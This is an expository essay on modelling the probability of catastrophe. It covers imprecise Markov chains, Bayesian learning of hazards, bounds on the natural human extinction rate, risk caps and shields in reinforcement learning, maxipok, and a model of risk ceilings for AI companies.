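An imprecise Markov chain replaces the single transition matrix with a set of matrices that the analyst considers possible. The lower and upper hitting probabilities are the infimum and supremum of the hitting probability over this set.

Suppose the reserve has a ceiling at 4 units, and the chance of a gain at each level is between 0.55 and 0.65. Starting from 2 units, the probability of ruin is highest, at 0.401, when the chance is 0.55 at every level, and lowest, at 0.225, when it is 0.65 at every level. These are the upper and lower hitting probabilities. The single estimate of 0.6 gave a probability of 0.308, without a range to show how far off it might be.

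Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, assume that the set of transition matrices has separately specified rows, so the choice of probabilities in one state does not restrict the choice in another. The bounds then solve the one-step equations of a Markov decision process in which a row is chosen in each state to minimise or maximise the hitting probability. The equation for the lower probability has only one solution once the states where that probability is 0 are given that value. The upper probability is still the minimal solution of its equation, which may have others. Their algorithms alternate between solving the equations for one matrix and choosing a better matrix. In tests, this took far fewer rounds than the worst-case bound allows.

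Letting each row of transition probabilities vary separately can make the bounds too wide. Suppose a firm must pass through two markets. One is safe and the other carries a 0.1 risk of ruin, but nobody knows which is which. The total risk is 0.1 either way. If the analyst gives each market its own range from 0 to 0.1, the upper hitting probability becomes 0.19 and the lower becomes 0, because the separate ranges allow both markets to be risky or both to be safe.

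The unknown probabilities may also change over time. *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Krak, T'Joens and De Bock, 2019) compares three definitions of an imprecise chain. One allows only a fixed transition matrix, another allows more general processes, and the third uses game-theoretic probability. All three give the same lower and upper bounds on hitting probabilities and mean hitting times, so an analyst computing these bounds doesn't have to decide whether the true matrix stays fixed.

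In a single finite chain, the mean hitting time is finite exactly when hitting is certain. Sangalli and colleagues show that this equivalence partly carries over to imprecise chains, where the upper mean time is finite if and only if the lower hitting probability is 1. If catastrophe is certain under every matrix in the set, the mean time is finite under each one. Some matrix in the set attains the largest of these means, so the upper mean time, which is the firm's average life under the most optimistic model, is also finite.

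The link fails when "lower" and "upper" change places. In their counterexample there are three states, and the target is state 2. For each whole number n ≥ 2, a matrix Tₙ moves the process from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1/n and to state 3 with probability 1/n², and otherwise leaves it in state 1. States 2 and 3 are absorbing. By the formula a/(a + b), the hitting probability from state 1 is

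(1/n) / (1/n + 1/n²) = n/(n + 1).

This is 2/3 for n = 2 and 0.99 for n = 99, and it tends to 1, so the upper hitting probability is 1. But no matrix in the set attains it. As n grows, Tₙ approaches the matrix under which nothing ever moves, whose hitting probability is 0. Every matrix in the set, including mixtures of these, either cuts state 1 off from the target or leaves some chance of ending in state 3. So the mean hitting time is infinite under all of them, even though the upper hitting probability is 1.

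Under the matrices with hitting probabilities closest to 1, the process also takes the longest to leave state 1. When n is one million, it stays there for about a million periods on average. With a deadline of ten periods, T₄ gives the highest probability of reaching the bad set, 0.78. An upper hitting probability of 1 can therefore overstate the danger to a decision-maker with a deadline.

### Averaging over hazards

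Bounds give no idea which values are likely. If the analyst can put weights on the possible models, she can average instead. Suppose a firm's hazard is either 0.001 or 0.1 in every period, with equal odds. Its chance of surviving 100 periods is

½ × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + ½ × 0.9¹⁰⁰ = 0.452.

Almost all of this comes from the low-hazard case, where the firm survives with probability 0.905. Averaging the hazards first gives 0.0505 and a survival probability of 0.9495¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, which is about 80 times too low.

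The firm draws its hazard once and keeps it, so it has an even chance of never facing the high hazard. Using the mean hazard would give the right survival probability if the firm instead drew a new hazard at random each period. It would then face the high hazard in about 50 of 100 periods and almost never survive. The probability of surviving n periods at hazard q is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is convex in q when n is at least 2, so its average is at least its value at the average hazard. The two are equal when n is 1.

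The ultimate hitting probability depends only on the weight the analyst gives to a hazard of exactly 0. If that weight is w and the other possible hazards are positive constants, the probability is 1 − w, regardless of how large those constants are. Both hazards above are positive, so w = 0 and catastrophe is certain.

### Learning from survival

Each safe period is evidence for the lower hazard. After n safe periods, the odds in its favour are (0.999/0.9)ⁿ, or about 1.11ⁿ, to 1. After ten, the probability of the low hazard has risen from 0.5 to 0.74, and the expected hazard has fallen from 0.0505 to 0.027. After 44, the expected hazard is 0.002. It falls because the analyst has learned which kind of firm this probably is, while the firm's actual hazard stays the same.

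When she has no short list of possible hazards, one traditional choice is a uniform prior, which treats every hazard between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The average of (1 − q)ⁿ over this range is 1/(n + 1), which is the probability of n safe periods. Dividing the probability of n + m safe periods by the probability of n gives the chance of m more:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 99 safe periods, the chance of catastrophe in the next one is 1/101, and the chance of surviving another 100 is one half. Before any observations, the formula gives P(τ > m) = 1/(m + 1), the same distribution as in the earlier example with hazards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Catastrophe is again certain in the long run, because the uniform prior assigns zero probability to a hazard of exactly 0.

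Lindy's law is a related pattern in which the expected remaining life of something that does not wear out is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies it to detectable signs of alien technology and shows that it makes the distribution of lifetimes follow a power law. An unknown constant hazard can produce this kind of pattern. With a prior density of 2q, which gives less weight to very low hazards than the uniform prior does, the expected number of further safe periods after n safe periods is n + 1.

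These forecasts depend heavily on the prior when m is much larger than n. A hundred safe periods are strong evidence against a hazard of 0.1, but they hardly distinguish 0.0001 from 0.00001. Over the next 100,000 periods, those two hazards give survival probabilities of about 0.00005 and 0.37.

### The natural rate of human extinction

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate its extinction rate by counting past extinctions. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead ask how high the rate from natural causes could be before humanity's survival to date becomes too improbable. If that rate is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is exp(−μt). The probability of surviving 200,000 years is 0.1 if μ is 1 in 87,000, and about one in a million if μ is 1 in 14,000.

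| Record of survival | Rate that gives it probability 0.1 | Rate that gives it probability one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, early fossils of modern humans | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years, older fossils from Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years, the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The bounds need no prior and no list of hazards, so they cover natural dangers nobody has thought of. If the rate has varied, they hold for its average. The middle column is weaker evidence than the last, since one species in ten would survive that long at the stated rate. The bottom row assumes that the risk to earlier members of the genus is a guide to the risk to us.

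One objection is that the record may come from a biased sample. Only a species that lasts long enough to develop science can date its own fossils. If developing science takes a very long time, every species that manages it will find a long record of survival behind it, even if extinction is common and its ancestors survived only by luck.

To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that a species becomes able to study its past at a random time, with a constant rate θ, and consider only species that do so before going extinct. They find that the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however small θ is. As θ tends to 0, the rate in the first row and middle column rises from 1.2 to 1.9 per 100,000 years, and the stricter one rises from 6.9 to 8.3.

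The bias is limited because a high extinction rate gives even lucky species little time to develop science. Suppose that extinction takes 1,000 years on average and the step to science takes a million. Few species ever reach science, but those that do reach it early, after about 1,000 years on average. They would therefore have a much shorter record of survival than ours.

This reply fails if science cannot arrive early. If it always takes a fixed time s, the first s years of the record carry no information, and the likelihood becomes exp(−μ(t − s)). With s close to 200,000 years, the record rules out almost no value of μ. Models with many required steps come close to this case, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider them implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is about 2 in a billion. They argue that anyone who takes such luck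 seriously should also allow some chance that language and science could develop unusually fast. They point to artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

They also compare the bounds with data that depend less on our own survival. Fossil estimates for mammals run up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, and the median human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years. Both are consistent with the bounds based on 200,000 years of human survival, but the highest mammal estimate is slightly above the tighter bound of 1 in 870,000 a year.

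The argument covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. It doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, and it may not apply to natural disease, which may spread further now than it did before modern travel. Still, for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have made extinction from it at least 14 times as likely, or 870 times on the most optimistic bound.

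### A threshold nobody can see

Sometimes the boundary of the bad set is more of a problem than the transition probabilities. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a planner who controls a stock, such as the carbon in the atmosphere or the number of infected people. If the stock ever exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe, which arrives after a random delay, at a constant rate λ. The planner sees only the arrival, so the catastrophe may already be inevitable without her knowing it. Their example is the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the point at which drastic melting becomes inevitable.

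Let F be the prior probability that the threshold lies below the highest stock so far, and let p be the prior probability that no catastrophe would have arrived by now. The legacy of the past, ℓ, is the probability that the planner has already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet arrived:

ℓ = 1 − (1 − F)/p.

Suppose F is 0.2, the stock rose all at once, and the average delay is 20 years. The legacy is 0.19 one year after the rise, 0.08 after 20 years and 0.01 after 60. So two planners with the same stock and prior can face different risks if one reached that stock more recently.

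Two reference levels determine the best policy. Q_D is the stock to aim for if the planner knows that she has already triggered the catastrophe. She can no longer prevent it, but she may reduce the damage by lowering the stock before it arrives. Q_E is the level at which she should stop raising the stock if she knows that she has not triggered it. Let G be the gain from a slightly higher stock and D the damage, both depending on the stock. Let r be the threshold's hazard rate, the chance per extra unit of stock of crossing the threshold, given that it lies higher up. Let k = λ/(λ + ρ) be the average discount factor for the delay, where ρ is the discount rate. Then

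at Q_D, G = kD′, and at Q_E, G = krD,

where D′ is the extra damage from one more unit of stock.

The first theorem covers the case Q_E < Q_D, where lowering the stock does little to limit the damage. If the stock starts low enough, the best policy never reduces it and takes it to a final level between Q_E and Q_D. At that level,

G = k[(1 − ℓ)rD + ℓD′].

The final stock is higher when the final legacy ℓ, the probability that the planner has already triggered the catastrophe, is higher. An extra unit can trigger the catastrophe only if she has not already done so, which has probability 1 − ℓ. Past exposure therefore makes her less cautious, because when disaster is more likely to be on its way, she risks less by going further and places more value on the benefits she can enjoy before it arrives.

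The theorem relates the final stock to the legacy at that time. Liski and Salanié show the effect of a higher starting legacy with a simple model of a carbon budget, where each unit of emissions has a constant value. Below a critical starting legacy, the planner emits at the highest rate for a while and then stops. Above it, she never stops and is certain to trigger the catastrophe.

The second theorem covers the opposite case, Q_D < Q_E, where a lower stock greatly reduces the damage. If the best path settles below both the highest possible threshold and the level the planner would choose without any risk of catastrophe, it ends at Q_E, or at the previous highest stock if that is at or above Q_E, regardless of the legacy. The path may fall first, because a planner with a high legacy cuts the stock in case disaster is coming. As time passes without disaster, the legacy shrinks and she lets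 the stock rise again.

In the carbon model, the switch depends on the numbers. Suppose a unit of emissions is worth 1 now and k = 1/2. If each unit in the stock adds less than 2 to the damage, the first theorem applies. If it adds 4, the second applies. In that case, a planner whose stock is above Q_E and at its highest level so far should hold it steady while the legacy is below 1/2. If the legacy is 1/2 or more, she should cut emissions as fast as possible for a time, then return to the old level and stay there.

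Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had milder restrictions than Finland and Norway early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In their explanation, Swedish officials thought the catastrophe was already under way. But that belief supports milder restrictions only in the first case and a stricter lockdown in the second, so we cannot infer the beliefs from the policies alone. Liski and Salanié also assume that lowering the stock can soften a catastrophe but cannot cancel or delay it once triggered, which makes fatalism more attractive.

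### Guarantees from samples

An engineer who can observe random disturbances but does not know their distribution may still want a guarantee for all future time. The discontinuity in the hitting probability makes this hard, because a finite sample cannot rule out a tiny hazard. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026), where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", avoids the problem with assumptions about which disturbances are possible.

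They assume that the engineer knows exactly how each disturbance changes the state, and that this effect is continuous. The disturbances are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Each draw always falls in a known, closed and bounded set, and has a positive chance of landing in any part of it. The safe region is also closed and bounded.

Under these assumptions, Wu and colleagues prove that the process has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set. This is a set of states that no possible disturbance can push the process out of. If there is none, the process is certain to leave the safe region eventually, wherever it starts. The reserve without a ceiling is an exception only because its levels are unbounded, so it can climb forever.

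An example is the machine whose deviation from its set point halves in each period before a shock is added. Suppose it fails when the deviation exceeds 10 in either direction. If no shock can exceed 4.9 in size, a machine within 9.8 of its set point always stays within 9.8, because half of 9.8 plus 4.9 is 9.8. If shocks can reach 5.1, a long enough run of large shocks in the same direction carries the deviation past 10 from any start, so the machine is certain to fail eventually, however rare such shocks are.

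The method has two stages. The engineer first computes a robust invariant set from the possible disturbances, without using any samples. She then looks for a function g that is at most 0 outside the safe region and that grows by a factor of at least γ > 1 at each step until the process enters the invariant set. A computer checks this condition for every state but only for the M disturbances in the sample. If g has m adjustable parameters and

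M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

then with confidence 1 − δ, the condition holds at each step with probability at least 1 − ε from every state the method certifies. Because g is bounded, it can grow only K times before the process must enter the invariant set. A process that starts in a certified state therefore stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. With ε = 0.03, δ = 0.001 and 15 parameters, the formula asks for 1,461 samples.

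The exponent K counts only the steps needed to reach the invariant set, so the guarantee does not weaken over time. In one test, the largest robust invariant set filled 10 per cent of the safe region, and the method certified about 87 per cent. The guarantee was 0.97 for states that needed one step and 0.63 for those that needed 15. From one starting point, the method guaranteed safety forever with probability 0.94, while the bound from an earlier finite-horizon method approached zero beyond 100 steps. On all nine systems tested, the region with a guarantee of at least 0.8 was larger than the region that either of two worst-case methods could certify.

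The confidence level accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. With δ = 0.001, the method gives a false guarantee for at most about one sample in 1,000. The confidence level does not account for a mistake about which disturbances are possible. If the largest shock in a sample of 1,461 is 4.8, the engineer cannot determine from the sample alone whether the largest possible shock is 4.9 or 5.1.

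## How should the risk of catastrophe be weighed against other goals?

A manager who wants only to avoid ruin can close her firm today. If she also wants it to earn money, she has to decide how much risk a given gain is worth.

### Caring about only one thing

Suppose that every path that hits C has a utility of −1 and every other path has a utility of 0. The expected utility of a policy is then

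−1 × P(τ < ∞) + 0 × P(τ = ∞) = −P(τ < ∞).

Minimising the hitting probability therefore maximises an expected utility, so it satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice. A deadline or a discount factor only changes the utilities. Minimising P(τ ≤ T) means assigning utility −1 to paths that hit C by period T, and minimising E[γ^τ] means assigning −γⁿ to paths that first hit C in period n.

Under these utilities, the rule also ignores earnings. It ranks closing above a venture that would earn the manager a million units with a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin. Even if the venture carried no risk, the rule would rank earning the million units and earning nothing equally.

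Caring only about expected wealth fails in the opposite way. Suppose that in each round the manager can stake any part of her wealth on an even-money bet, which she wins with probability 0.6. Staking everything multiplies her expected wealth by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, more than any smaller stake would, so she stakes everything every time. After ten rounds her expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times what she started with. But she has anything left only if she won all ten bets, in which case she has 1,024 times her original wealth. This one outcome accounts for the whole average, yet its probability is only 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, and her probability of avoiding ruin falls to zero as the number of rounds grows.

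This rule is just as coherent as the first. A common remedy is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, known as the Kelly criterion. She then stakes a fifth of her wealth each round, so her expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.48 in ten rounds and her actual wealth never reaches 0. However, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, she would refuse any bet that could leave her with nothing, however small the chance and however large the prize.

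### Absolute priority for safety

Another option is to minimise the hitting probability first and use other goals only to break ties. Ties are rare in practice because almost every action changes the risk slightly, so the other goals hardly ever matter. An error in the tenth decimal place of a risk estimate can then determine whether a firm thrives or sits idle.

This rule also violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom implies that if a large gain is better than a small one, it is still better when it comes with a small enough chance of disaster. Under absolute priority, any chance of disaster, however small, makes the large gain the worse option. Yet most people accept such chances when they cross a road to buy something.

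In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule for investors that he called safety first. The investor names a disastrous level of return, d, and tries to minimise the probability of falling to it or below. Suppose she knows only the mean m and the standard deviation s of each portfolio's return. If m is above d, Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(return ≤ d) ≤ (s / (m − d))²,

so she chooses the portfolio with the largest value of (m − d)/s.

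The choice can depend heavily on d. Suppose she can divide her money between a deposit that pays 2 per cent for certain and a fund with a mean return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 20. If d is 0, she puts everything in the deposit, which always returns more than that. If d is 5 per cent, the deposit is certain to fall short, so she puts everything in the fund, even though it too falls short with probability 0.40 if returns are normally distributed. She takes the risk for the same reason that bold play suits a gambler who must reach a goal at bad odds.

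### Maxipok and its critics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a similar priority for humanity as a whole. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he recommends the maxipok rule, under which people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If C is the set of existential catastrophes, following maxipok means minimising P(τ < ∞).

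Bostrom defends the rule by pointing out that, under many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. If so, an ordinary comparison of expected values favors safety, even without a special preference for it.

The value of removing this century's risk depends on the hazards that come later. Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and every century has the same hazard q. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − q)/q, which is 4v for q = 0.2 and 999v for q = 0.001. Removing this century's risk raises these values to 5v and 1,000v. The gain is exactly v in both cases, because the later hazards remain. But if a million later centuries carry no risk, removing a risk of 0.2 this century is worth about 200,000v. Anyone arguing that safety should take priority therefore needs a reason to expect hazards to fall.

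Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a different criticism, which is that safety is not the only thing that can change the long-term future. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let K be the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, counting catastrophe as 0. Compared with a baseline b, an action x changes expected value by

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

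The first term is the gain from lower risk, and the second is the gain from a better future if no catastrophe occurs. Maxipok is based only on the first term.

Forethought's example is a proposed world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to 0. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. If K_b is 100, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (−5) = −5. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice even though it lowers expected value from 99 to 95. With the same 5 per cent loss of value, the government would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent.

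Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, because then no action could change K much. Forethought calls this claim Dichotomy and considers several arguments for it. One is that any decent civilisation will eventually converge on a nearly ideal form. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Another argument is that value has an upper limit, which many good futures would nearly reach. A third is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than almost all others, so a civilisation either finds them or achieves comparatively little. But different groups may divide the resources. If half goes to the best uses and half is wasted, the future has about half of its possible value, which is neither close to worthless nor close to the maximum.

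Defenders of maxipok reply that it is only a rule of thumb, so a counterexample does not refute it. Critics would have to show that some other usable rule leads to better decisions. Countries that disagree about the ideal future may also find it easier to agree on preventing the end of the world. And many bad forms of lock-in may destroy so much value that they count as existential catastrophes, in which case preventing them is already part of following maxipok.

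These replies support using maxipok as a default when nobody can estimate the other effects of a decision. They do not support using it in the world government example, where the 5 per cent loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe but outweighs the reduction in risk.

### Risk caps and lotteries

Under a risk cap, the decision-maker pursues her other goals while keeping the probability of catastrophe within a set limit. Unlike absolute priority, a cap makes every risk below the limit acceptable.

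Suppose option A has an expected reward of 10 and a risk of 0.3, while option B has an expected reward of 4 and a risk of 0.1. If risk is capped at 0.2, the manager can choose B but not A. She does better by tossing a fair coin to choose between them, which gives an expected reward of 7 and a risk of 0.2. Every other lottery between A and B either exceeds the cap or has a lower expected reward.

The manager's preferences conflict with the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if she prefers X to Y, she should also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, since the tosses differ only when the coin selects X or Y. She prefers B to A because A breaks the cap. If Z is also B, the first toss always gives B, so she should prefer B to a toss between A and B. She prefers the toss instead, and no assignment of utilities to outcomes can produce these preferences.

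The coin also creates a problem after it lands. If it selects A, the manager faces a risk of 0.3. If she applies the cap again, she must refuse A and take B. She would get B whichever way the coin fell, so the lottery that looked best in advance was never available to her.

Limits on the hazard have a similar flaw. Suppose one policy has a hazard of 0.5 in the first period only, and another has the same hazard in the second period only. Choosing between them by coin toss gives a hazard of 1/4 in the first period and 1/3 in the second, so the coin toss meets a limit of 0.4 that both policies exceed. The total risk is 0.5 in all three cases.

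### Caps that renew

A cap can allow far more risk than it seems to if the manager applies it separately to each decision. Ten successive ventures with a risk of 10 per cent each have a total risk of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. To keep the total at 10 per cent, ten equally risky ventures could each have a risk of only about 1.05 per cent.

One response is to require that the risk of ever hitting C stay below the cap from every state. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2023) studies this requirement for deterministic policies and shows that it can make learning unstable.

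Suppose a driver at a junction must keep her probability of crashing at or below 0.15. She can take a longer road that is always safe, or a shortcut that leads to a crash with probability 0.1, to her destination with probability 0.3 and back to the junction with probability 0.6. If she tries the shortcut once and plans to take the long road if she returns to the junction, her risk is 0.1, which is allowed. If she takes the shortcut every time, her risk is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, which is too high. A program that checks each action by assuming it will follow its current policy afterwards would switch from the long road to the shortcut, switch back because the new policy breaks the cap, and then repeat the cycle.

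An earlier method by Lee and colleagues stopped such switching by keeping every past constraint on an action in force, so a wrong estimate early in learning could rule out a good action. In 2023 they proved that a new method is stable, but the method's policies are overly cautious. A relaxed version is less cautious and remains stable on their example, though it is a heuristic.

### Spending a risk allowance

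Another solution is to treat the cap as an allowance that the manager uses up as she takes risks. Suppose she starts with an allowance of 0.10 and takes on a venture with a risk of 0.04. If she survives, which has probability 0.96, her remaining allowance is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.96 = 0.0625. Her total risk is then at most 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10 if she stays within this allowance.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to train agents that learn by trial and error. They add the current allowance q to the state. When the agent chooses an action a in state x, it also chooses an allowance q(y) for each possible next state y, subject to two conditions:

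- The average of the new allowances, Σ P_a(x, y) q(y), is at most q.
- Each q(y) is at least u(y), an upper bound on the smallest risk that any policy could achieve from y.

The bound u is 1 in every unsafe state, so the allowance must also be 1 there. Since the allowance never rises on average, it is a supermartingale certificate, and an agent that starts with an allowance of p hits the unsafe set with probability at most p. The bound u must also be a valid certificate for the best policy, of the kind used for finite models, so that the agent always has an action within its allowance.

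The allowance also lets the manager carry out either result of her lottery. She starts with 0.2, and the coin toss raises this to 0.3 if it selects A or lowers it to 0.1 if it selects B. But two managers with identical firms and prospects may have to act differently because of how an earlier coin toss turned out. Someone who cares only about what can still happen may find this arbitrary.

A shield restricts the agent's choices. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if u equals the smallest achievable risk, the best policy within the shield is also the best policy under the cap. If u is only close to that risk, the policy's reward is still close to the best possible, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the cap. They compute u by interval iteration, which gives the upper bound that the guarantee requires.

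They tested the shield on six simulated tasks, counting variants. In one, an agent fills a buffer of data packets and may use its fast setting in at most half of the periods, with a cap of 0.001. In others, the agent moves around a grid with bombs (cap 0.05) or crosses a bridge over lava (cap 0.01). The largest task was a version of Pac-Man (cap 0.01), which had more than 100,000 states even after they left out the coins, which don't affect safety.

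The shielded agent stayed within the cap throughout training and testing in every task. It reached or nearly reached the maximum reward in the bomb and bridge tasks. Two established methods for learning under constraints, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, seemed to learn the constraint but earned less reward in every task. An unconstrained agent usually learned slightly faster than the shielded one, and much faster on the bridge, where the direct route is too dangerous.

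The shield has an advantage in this comparison because it starts with a correct model of the dangers, while the other two methods must learn about them from experience. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the model's transition probabilities is a strong assumption. If those probabilities are wrong, the agent's calculated risk can stay within its allowance while its actual risk is much larger.

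### A monthly ceiling with a deadline

The caps on AI companies' risk that Gan studies also reset each month. In Gan's main scenario, the cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each, which allows a total risk of 77.2 per cent over 30 months. A company can keep its risk far below the cap, and Gan asks when it can meet both the cap and a deadline.

In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its systems more capable and safety research. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and the hazard rate is

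[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × exp(−S).

h(F) is the danger of operating a system with capability F, and k(F) is the danger of each step forward. As in the models of technological growth, slower progress increases the total danger from operation and leaves the total from the steps unchanged. Slowing down therefore reduces the overall risk only if the company learns enough in the extra time. In one of Gan's examples, fixed limits on computing power lengthen development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the delay raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

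The scenario's numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI systems take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Other estimates are much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan finds that a lower probability scales down the hazard and the matching ceiling together, so it does not change how productive safety research has to be.

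The deadline allows every milestone to arrive up to 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's operating hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company needs S to reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. Under Gan's central assumption about how productive safety research is, the company can add at most about 0.236 to S each month, even if it uses all its computing power for that research. Reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 available. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

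Gan then describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the central assumption. The company puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, then follows the original full-speed path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of a half, and the rest can go to safety. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the total risk is 8 per cent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. Gan leaves open whether any plan works when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the central assumption.

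A ceiling on risk does not determine how long development will take. Gan simulates a company that slows down just enough to stay at the ceiling. The company finishes a year late under the central assumption, 25 months late if safety research is half as productive, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive. Rules that set how companies divide their computing power fix the dates but leave the risk uncertain.

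The promises are easier to keep because the model assumes that early safety knowledge fully protects later systems, assessors can measure the hazard, the company obeys the rule, and the danger ends when development ends. If half of the knowledge is lost as capability rises, the plan needs productivity above the central value. The model also represents rivals only through the deadline, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

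### Putting a price on risk

Instead of a cap, the manager can subtract a penalty from the expected reward and maximise

expected reward − λ × P(τ < ∞),

where λ is the cost of a catastrophe in units of reward. This is ordinary expected utility, so it satisfies the independence axiom and does not depend on past coin tosses. The table compares options A and B, the lottery between them and doing nothing.

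| Option | Reward | Risk | Score, λ = 20 | Score, λ = 35 | Score, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Even lottery | 7 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is best when λ is below 30, B is best between 30 and 40, and doing nothing is best above 40. With finitely many options, a large enough λ leads to the same choice as giving safety absolute priority.

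A policy with the best penalized score for some positive λ also earns the most reward under a cap equal to its own risk, because any policy with more reward and no more risk would score higher. Conversely, the best lottery under a cap of 0.2 attains the best penalized score when λ = 30. This value of λ is the extra reward per unit of extra risk in moving from B to A, (10 − 4)/(0.3 − 0.1).

At λ = 30, however, A, B and every lottery between them all score 1, so the manager has no reason to choose the lottery that meets the cap. A small change in λ moves her risk between 0.1 and 0.3. A program that raises λ when the risk is above 0.2 and lowers it when the risk is below 0.2 may keep switching between A and B.

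Some options that are best under a cap are never best under a penalty. Suppose the manager cannot randomise and has another option, with a reward of 6 and a risk of 0.2. This option is her best choice under a cap of 0.2. But A scores higher than it whenever λ is below 40, and B scores higher than it whenever λ is above 20, so it is not the best choice under any penalty.

A penalty also does not limit the risk. With λ = 35 the manager chooses B, but if all the rewards double, A scores 9.5 and B scores 4.5, so she switches to A and triples her risk. The switch is reasonable if λ accurately measures how bad the catastrophe is. If λ is a guess, or if other people would bear most of the harm, a cap offers more protection because it limits the risk however large the rewards are.

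### When reward maximisation leads to caution or gambling

Someone who maximises long-run reward has a reason to avoid ruin even without an explicit penalty, because ruin ends all future rewards. Yujiao Chen's *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* studies how strong this reason is. The decision-maker again chooses between a safe and a risky action, and she is ruined if her position falls to 0. Her reward in each period is the change in her position, and she discounts later rewards. Chen solved the model by value iteration for 495 parameter combinations.

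When the position tends to grow, the best policy is cautious near the boundary. In one example, the safe action gains 1 unit, while the risky one gains 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30. The risky action gains 5.1 units on average, yet the best policy takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest to ruin. A loss there would end the process, forfeiting future gains and incurring a penalty of 100. With a discount factor of 0.95, future gains are worth about 5.1/0.05 = 102 units far from the boundary.

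When the position tends to decline under both actions, the best policy takes the risky action near the boundary. In another example, the safe action loses 16 units, while the risky one gains 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, an average loss of 18. The best policy takes the risky action in the 16 states nearest to ruin. In all 69 declining configurations that Chen tested, the best policy took the risky action in the states closest to the boundary.

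A penalty of 100,000 for ruin does not prevent this gambling, because ruin is certain under every policy and the decision-maker can only delay it. From 16 units, the safe action leads to ruin in the next period, with a discounted penalty of 95,000. Winning the gamble takes her to 46 units and delays ruin by at least three periods, which lowers the discounted penalty to at most about 81,500. She wins with probability 0.4, so gambling reduces the expected discounted penalty by at least 5,400, far more than the 2 extra units she expects to lose immediately.

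The title of Chen's paper refers to prospect theory, a psychological account in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, often by a factor of about 2.25. Chen finds a similar ratio in the value of a position. Far from the boundary, let D be the amount by which the risk of ruin lowers that value. If wins and losses are the same size, each win multiplies D by some factor z and each loss divides it by z. With discount factor γ and winning probability p, this gives

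1 = γ[pz + (1 − p)/z].

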